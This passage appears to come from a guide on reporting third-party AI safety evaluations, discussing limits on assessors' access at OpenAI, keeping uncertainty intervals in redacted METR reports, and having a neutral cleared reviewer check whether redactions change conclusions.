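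Vague descriptions of access can mislead. OpenAI said it was giving its new assessors "deep access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A summary should list what the replicator asked for, what it received and when. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain limits on its access as an essential part of the arrangement.

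Secrecy is seldom a good reason to leave out an uncertainty interval. METR's report estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The report was heavily redacted but kept the interval, which shows readers that the true figure could easily be above or below two. In the invented example, the interval around the rival's better result of 60% includes the 55% threshold, so the rival should say only that the model is probably above the threshold.

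Ranges also make it harder to publish a more confident conclusion than the private evidence supports. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By his account, Anthropic's best estimate in the private version was slightly under two and probably too high, but the company also thought a figure above two was plausible. The public statement was consistent with the estimate but left out this uncertainty.

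Someone other than the developer should decide whether redactions change the conclusion. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. SecureBio's rules also require it to state whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. When the replicator is a competitor, readers may doubt its word too, so a neutral person with security clearance should check. That person would first read the public version and write down what it seems to show and how confident a reader should be, then do the same with the full version. If the two answers differ, the companies should rewrite the summary before publishing it.
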